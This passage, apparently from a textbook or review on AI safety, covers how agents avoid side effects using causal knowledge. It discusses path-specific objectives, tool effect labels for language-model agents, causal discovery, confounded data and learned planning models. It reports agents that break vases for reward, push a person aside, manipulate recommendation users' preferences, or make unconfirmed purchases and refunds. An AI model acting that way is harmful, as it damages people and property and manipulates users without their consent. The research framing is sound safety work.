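| 40 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At a weight of 10, the robot can underestimate the danger by more than half and still protect the vase. With a very large weight, it can underestimate the danger even more, but it will stay still if it wrongly predicts even a small effect from taking the detour. The robot needs more precise probability estimates when damage is severe but unlikely. If the chance of a fire is 0.001, an error of 0.001 can make the fire seem impossible.

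The agent must also predict far enough ahead to reach the damage, or at least the point after which it can't prevent the damage. With the open front door, it has to predict as far as the gust of wind. Errors accumulate over long predictions. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it gets all 50 steps of a prediction right only 61% of the time. Discounting reduces the weight of distant errors, but also that of distant damage. With γ = 0.9, an event 50 steps from now has a weight of about 0.005.

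### Avoiding damage without an explicit model

Some agents avoid damage without any explicit causal model. The SafeLife agent with the attainable utility preservation penalty had no component that predicted the next state of the board, yet it disturbed far fewer green cells than an agent without the penalty. A penalty learned from people's complaints does not require an explicit causal model either. Richens and colleagues trace the idea to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of it.

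This is a good objection to the claim that every safe agent must contain a causal graph, but it does not show that an agent can do without causal knowledge. An estimate of how much reward the agent could obtain after pushing a crate is a prediction about an intervention, even if the agent stores it as a single number. If the agent had learned that number from confounded records, the number would be wrong in the same way as an explicit causal model learned from the same records.

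How much an agent needs to know also depends on what it does. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal at goals it must achieve with its next action without its policy containing any information about the transition probabilities. A robot with a narrow job in a stable room may need only a few learned penalties.

Those penalties are less useful when the room changes. Suppose a robot has learned to avoid one spot on the floor because people complained when it broke a vase there. If the owners move the vase and the robot's state does not record where it is, the robot will keep avoiding the old spot and may walk into the vase in its new place.

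## Building causal knowledge into an agent

A designer who knows how an environment works can draw a causal graph of it and base the agent's objective on that graph. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, for example, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use graphs called causal influence diagrams to work out which variables an agent has a reason to control, then change the objective to remove that reason.

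### Damage as a means to reward

The reward of 3 for sweeping up shards can give the robot a reason to break the vase. Suppose the vase stands beside the direct path, so the robot can cross in 4 steps without touching it or swerve through it and cross in 6. Going straight earns 10 − 4 = 6 and swerving earns 10 − 6 + 3 = 7, so the robot takes the longer path and breaks the vase.

```
        Route (decision)
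          |          |
          v          v
        Steps       Vase
          |          |
          v          v
        Reward (utility)
```

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it could change its reward by setting X separately from everything else its action affects. Write U for the total reward under an optimal policy, and U(Xₐ) for the reward if X alone took the value it would have had under some action a. The incentive exists if, for some a and every optimal policy,

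E[U(Xₐ)] ≠ E[U].

In the example, the swerve is the best route and earns 7. If only the vase were changed to the condition a straight crossing leaves it in, there would be no shards and the swerve would earn 4. The robot therefore has a control incentive on the vase.

The diagram gives a quicker test, because a control incentive on X is possible only if arrows lead from the decision through X to the utility. With the original reward, the diagram has no arrow from Vase to Reward, so the robot has no incentive to control the vase, though it still breaks any vase in its way.

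### Rewarding only some effects

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for "delicate" parts of the state, such as a person's political beliefs, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. People may disagree about which beliefs are better, or think it wrong for a designer to rank them. Leaving beliefs out of the reward does not protect them, because a system that recommends articles can earn more clicks by changing its users' beliefs in ways that make the users more predictable.

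A path-specific objective rewards an action only for the effects that do not pass through the delicate variable Z. The designer picks a default action ā and predicts the value that Z would have under it, written Z(ā). The agent then values each action a at

U(a, Z(ā)),

the reward it would get if Z had its default value and everything else responded to a. In the vase room, let the vase be the delicate variable and let the default be a route that leaves it whole.

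| Position of the vase | Route | Ordinary reward | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the direct path | Straight across | 6 | 6 |
| Beside the direct path | Swerve through the vase | 7 | 4 |
| On the direct path | Straight across, through the vase | 9 | 6 |
| On the direct path | Detour | 4 | 4 |

The path-specific objective stops the robot from swerving to break the vase, because the shards no longer add to the value of that route. But when the vase stands on the direct path, the robot still walks through it to save two steps, because the objective lacks the penalty for breakage that an impact measure would add.

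Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a small made-up world. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path beside a river. The long path earns a reward of 1, and the short path earns 10 only if the person is out of the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. An agent whose objective treats the person as still on the path, whatever the agent does, expects to earn nothing from the short path, so it takes the long one.

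This agent still adapts to what happens. When the experimenters gave it a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short path, since waiting would not have helped. It earned 1.43 on average. Subtracting 11 for each push, a penalty that its own objective did not include, lowers this to 0.9. The ordinary agent, which always pushed, scored −1 with the same penalty.

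The other experiment simulated a recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked on an article became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever they were shown. The users' preferences were the delicate variable, but the service was allowed to increase their loyalty. Over 100 runs, path-specific objectives reduced the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, left the growth in loyalty about the same, and added less than 15% to the training time.

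### The stability assumption

Users' preferences still drifted in that experiment, even when the service picked articles at random, because in this simulation any article makes users more interested in its topic. An accurate service shows people the same topics repeatedly, so it shifts their preferences whether or not it gains from doing so.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore also need to assume what they call stability, which means that actions not aimed at the delicate variable are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. A vase is not stable, since a robot can break it just by passing. Political beliefs may be more stable because people already withstand influence from many directions. But if the articles that a user finds most interesting also radicalise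 that user, a service can do harm just by recommending interesting articles. A single example can show that a system is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that one is stable.

The method also needs causal knowledge that experiments cannot always supply. In a task with several steps, the robot's next position may affect both its reward and the delicate variable. The method must then calculate the reward from the position that follows the real action, and the delicate variable from the position that follows the default action, but in any experiment the robot has only one position. A simulator can combine the two. Otherwise, the designer can assume a rule for how the delicate variable changes by itself, or hold it at its present value. Either approximation removes the incentive to influence the delicate variable, though the calculated reward may be inaccurate.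 Someone must also draw the causal graph and decide which parts of the world are delicate.

### Tools that declare their effects

Drawing a causal graph of a whole office would be a lot of work. But language-model agents act through a fixed list of tools, and a designer can label each tool with its effects. Kovalenko and Redchych built a simulated office called EffectWorld with 18 such tools for contacts, calendars, email and task lists.

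| Declared effect | Meaning | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes from its inputs alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Skip it if the answer is known |
| Read | Looks at the state | List emails | Do not repeat without a write in between |
| Write | Makes a change that can be corrected | Move a meeting | Read what it will change first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that cannot be taken back | Delete a meeting, send an email | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

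Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipient will have read it. Each tool also declares the records it reads and writes, and whether calling it twice has the same result as calling it once. A program can then replay an agent's calls and detect three kinds of violation: a destructive call without confirmation, a repeated write that duplicates its effect, and a write to a record the agent has not read.

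In most of the experiments, Kovalenko and Redchych did not show the models these labels. They used the labels to generate correct examples and check behaviour, and told the models the main rules in ordinary words. They trained the models by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, rather than by reinforcement learning. Their first training set had about 6,000 correct runs in the office and 15,000 public examples of tool use. A cleaned version dropped public examples that taught the model to refuse requests it could have carried out.

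The main model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters. It was tested on 775 office tasks, including some types that were not in its training, and on 547 tasks in an online shop whose tools were also new to it.

| Training | Violations per office task | Office tasks completed | Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 52% | 7 |
| First training set | 0.003 | 81% | 37 |
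| Cleaned training set | 0.004 | 82% | 24 |
| Cleaned set, with effect labels visible | 0.008 | 81% | 19 |
| Cleaned set, with examples of declining unsuitable tools | 0.004 | 83% | 64 |

Training almost eliminated violations in the office but increased unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds in the shop. The model seems to have learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before doing anything irreversible. Showing it the effect labels and renaming the tools in a third of the office examples reduced unconfirmed calls only from 24 to 19, and the drop in violations was not statistically significant. Three other small models also made more unconfirmed calls after training, but this is weaker evidence because they completed only 8–14% of the shop tasks before training and so had few chances to do damage.

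The training also failed on requests that identified a contact only by a first name that two contacts shared. The agent was supposed to ask which one the user meant, and a correct guess did not count as success. Every version of Qwen3-4B scored 0% on these tasks, including versions trained to avoid specific mistakes such as guessing missing information. After training on the first set, the model invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 meeting tasks. As in SABENCH, the agent lacked information about the user's wishes. An effect label can indicate that an invitation reaches other people, but it does not identify which contact the user meant.

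The violation count also misses some mistakes of this kind. The simulated user confirms any proposal it recognises, even one to delete the wrong meeting, and the checker then counts the deletion as confirmed. All the models had at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might make better use of the labels. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest renaming every tool in every example, or training in a third domain, to separate the habit of asking from the tool names.

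### Finding what caused a particular change

A label describes what a tool does in general. To tell its own effects from other people's, an agent must also work out what caused a particular change. In *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definitions of an actual cause are too broad. In their example, a machine pushes a block from position 50 to position 52 while an obstacle stands behind it at position 20. Under the usual definitions, the obstacle is a cause of the movement, because the block would have stayed put if the obstacle had been directly in front of it. By the same reasoning, an obstacle three million metres away would also be a cause.

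Their remedy is to divide the possible states into regions according to which variables matter there. When the obstacle is well out of the way, the block's final position depends only on the machine. When it is just ahead of the block, the position depends on both. A variable is a "functional actual cause" only if it belongs to the set that matters in the region containing the actual state, and if changing that set could have changed the outcome. Many divisions are possible, so the definition uses the one with the smallest total of

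(number of states in the region) × (number of variables that matter there),

added up over all regions. This favours divisions in which rare circumstances, such as a blocked path, have their own small region.

Checking every division is impossible in a large environment. Chuck and colleagues instead train two neural networks on recorded states and outcomes. One selects variables for each state, and the other predicts the outcome from the selected variables alone. Training adjusts both to reduce

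number of selected variables + β × prediction error.

A variable therefore stays in the selection only if it improves the prediction enough to justify its place.

Tests in simulated worlds with known causes compared this method with three others. When a robot pushed a block among obstacles, the method misidentified the causes 13% of the time, compared with 22% for the best alternative. In a version of the video game Breakout, where the task was to identify what moved the ball, the rates were 3.6% and 10%, though the alternative's results varied a lot. In seven artificial systems, the method's error ranged from 0.2% to 9.3%. It was clearly better than the alternatives in most of these, but in one with larger variables it was level with the best alternative, at 7.7% against 8.0%. Without careful tuning, the method can label everything a cause, or nothing.

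An impact measure could use such a method to penalize a robot only for changes that its own actions caused, so it would not penalize the robot when a passer-by breaks the vase. Chuck and colleagues did not test this. Their method also selects variables by how well they predict, so hidden confounders can make it misidentify causes. In the delivery records that omit the supervisor, it could select the side door as a cause of success.

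### Learning by intervening

An agent can avoid such errors by changing one thing and watching what follows. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) calls experimentation the canonical way to discover causal structure in science, and notes that children also experiment. It contrasts experimentation with reinforcement learning, which typically concerns only the agent's own actions and the rewards that follow them.

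Some researchers reward agents for discovering causal relationships. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) notes that an agent that only watches may mistake an effect for a cause, and may never reach the states in which some causal relationships matter. The paper's agent earns a curiosity reward equal to its total uncertainty, measured as entropy, about which variables affect which. It then sets a variable to a chosen value and observes whether the others change. According to the review of earlier work in *Parameter Estimation using Reinforcement Learning Causal Curiosity* (2025), other agents alternate between such interventions and using the resulting causal graph to learn.

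Recent surveys devote more attention to using causal graphs than to finding them. The general algorithm in da Costa Cunha and colleagues' 2025 survey takes a graph, "known or estimated", as input and checks whether the available data are enough to calculate the effects of actions. Bareinboim and colleagues, in their 2026 introduction, have the agent learn what it can from existing records before it experiments, and also consider which variables it should intervene on. They discuss learning the causal model itself only at the end, among further tasks.

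Curiosity can lead an agent to cause damage. If the robot is unsure whether a collision breaks porcelain, its uncertainty adds to its curiosity reward: one bit if it assigns breakage a probability of 0.5, and about half a bit if it assigns 0.1. In both cases, it gets more reward for approaching the vase than it would if it already knew the answer. One collision would teach it a lot about vases, but if the vase is unique, the robot would learn this too late to protect it.

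Rare damage is harder to learn about by trial and error. If one crossing in a thousand starts a fire, the robot needs about 3,000 crossings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fire, and it would have to start several to estimate their probability well.

### Learning about damage without causing it

Researchers have proposed several ways around this problem. The most obvious is to train the agent in a simulator, where breaking a vase does no harm. ToolEmu, which Kovalenko and Redchych describe, replaces an agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them, so that risky actions have no real consequences. But an agent can learn correct causal knowledge from a simulator only where the simulator is accurate. If the programmer let vases survive collisions, the robot will learn that collisions don't break vases.

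Limited real experience can correct some of these errors. In an example from da Costa Cunha and colleagues, a car learns in simulation how steering affects its movement, then uses a small amount of road data to adapt its vision. This works if the physics is the same in simulation and on the road and only the appearance differs. Someone therefore needs the causal knowledge of which parts carry over.

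An agent could also restrict itself to trials it can undo. Kovalenko and Redchych mention a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and colleagues that learns which changes are reversible from the order in which observations occur. A vase is whole before it is broken and never afterwards, so a robot that has seen enough recordings can infer that breaking a vase is permanent. The robot still needs a source for those recordings. If it tests a cheap cup instead, it must assume that the vase will break in the same way.

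For language-model agents, *CIVeX* (2026) proposes checking the causal effect of each tool call before executing it. The checker can execute the call, reject it, request an experiment with limited risk, or abstain. It requests the experiment when existing knowledge does not determine the call's effect. The evaluation used synthetic causal models, and the paper lists a case study on real workflows as a next step.

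Data from other people's actions, including accidents such as broken vases, can spare the agent many experiments, but confounding makes the data difficult to use. If the delivery records showed when the supervisor was present, the robot could correct for confounding by back-door adjustment, which means comparing open and closed doors separately for days with and without the supervisor, then averaging the results.

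Often the records contain only a proxy, a rough substitute for the confounder. Suppose they show whether the supervisor's car was outside, which matches the supervisor's presence 90% of the time. Adjusting for the car in the same way gives the following estimates.

| | Door open | Door closed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Adjusted for the car | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
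| Adjusted for the supervisor | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

The proxy removes less than half of the error. A success earns a reward of 10 and opening the door reduces the reward by 1, so the robot still predicts a net gain from opening it. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues introduce an algorithm of this kind and test it in environments built to contain confounding and a useful proxy. They report that it earned 65% more reward than an algorithm that ignored the proxy, and roughly halved the error in predicting a policy's value.

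When no adjustment is possible, da Costa Cunha and colleagues advise that the agent look for more evidence or calculate the range of answers that fits the data, rather than fall back on the raw correlation. For example, the operator who could see the vase took the direct path on 80% of crossings and broke nothing. The records do not show what the direct path would have done on the other 20%. If the robot always goes direct, the breakage rate is therefore between 0 and 0.2, and the direct path is worth between 5 and 6. Both exceed the detour's value of 4, so the robot can choose the direct path without an experiment.

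If the vase had stood on the path half the time, the operator would have gone direct on only half the crossings. The breakage rate could then be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the direct path would be worth between 3.5 and 6, so the records would no longer show which path is better. A robot that judged each path by its worst case would take the detour. Careful people leave many such gaps in the records because they avoid the actions whose damage the agent most needs to learn about.

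*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* estimates harm from existing data. For each recorded case, it estimates whether the person would have done better under a different action and lowers the recorded outcome accordingly. Any standard algorithm can then learn a policy from the adjusted data. In simulations, this method reduced harm while keeping outcomes fairly good. The estimates depend on assumptions, since even a perfect trial may not reveal how many patients a treatment killed.

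### Learned planning models

Planning programs face a related choice between knowledge that people write down and knowledge that a program learns. Klassen and colleagues, in their 2022 position paper on learned planning models, point out that people used to write a planner's model and its goal together. The model included little beyond what the goal needed, and the person who wrote the goal knew everything in it. If a program learns the model from data, the person who writes the goal may know much less. They list six ways in which a goal can end up incomplete:

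- The person does not realise that a side effect is possible, for example that a robot could break a vase by driving into it.
- The person misunderstands what a term in the model refers to, such as how small an object must be to count as "small".
- The person does not know all the terms in the model and so cannot express everything they want.
- The model has no term for the side effect, so nobody can forbid it directly.
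- The model wrongly treats the side effect as impossible, and the person relies on it.
- The person expects the planner to fill in the gaps with common sense, as another human would.

Learning makes several of these more likely. Somebody who receives a finished model isn't forced to think about vases, as they might be if they had to write down what happens when a robot moves forward. Wider use of planners would also mean more untrained users, who may expect the program to understand unstated social norms.

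Yet a learned model could also help a planner avoid side effects that its user forgot to rule out. A general-purpose model might have thousands of fluents, including one for whether the vase is broken, even though the goal specifies only the robot's position. The planner could then look for a plan that changes as few fluents as possible, or one that leaves other agents able to reach their goals. The planner that cleaned up oil for the beaver and the raccoon relied on such fluents, but its designers had written the ones for oil by hand.

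A learned model may lack such a vocabulary. If a program builds its own description of the world from camera images and keeps only what helps with its task, it may leave out the vase. Klassen and colleagues therefore want learning algorithms to record more of an action's effects than any one goal requires.

People can sometimes make up for fluents missing from the model. Klassen and colleagues describe an earlier method that offers the user several different plans to choose from. A user who knows that porcelain breaks could pick the detour, even if the model had no fluent for vases. But the user has to compare plans for every task, and the method works only if at least one of them is harmless. Klassen and colleagues also suggest that a planner should monitor side effects while it carries out a plan, and that planning competitions should include tasks with incomplete goals, since the goals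 in standard tasks are assumed to list everything people want. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiments with learned models.
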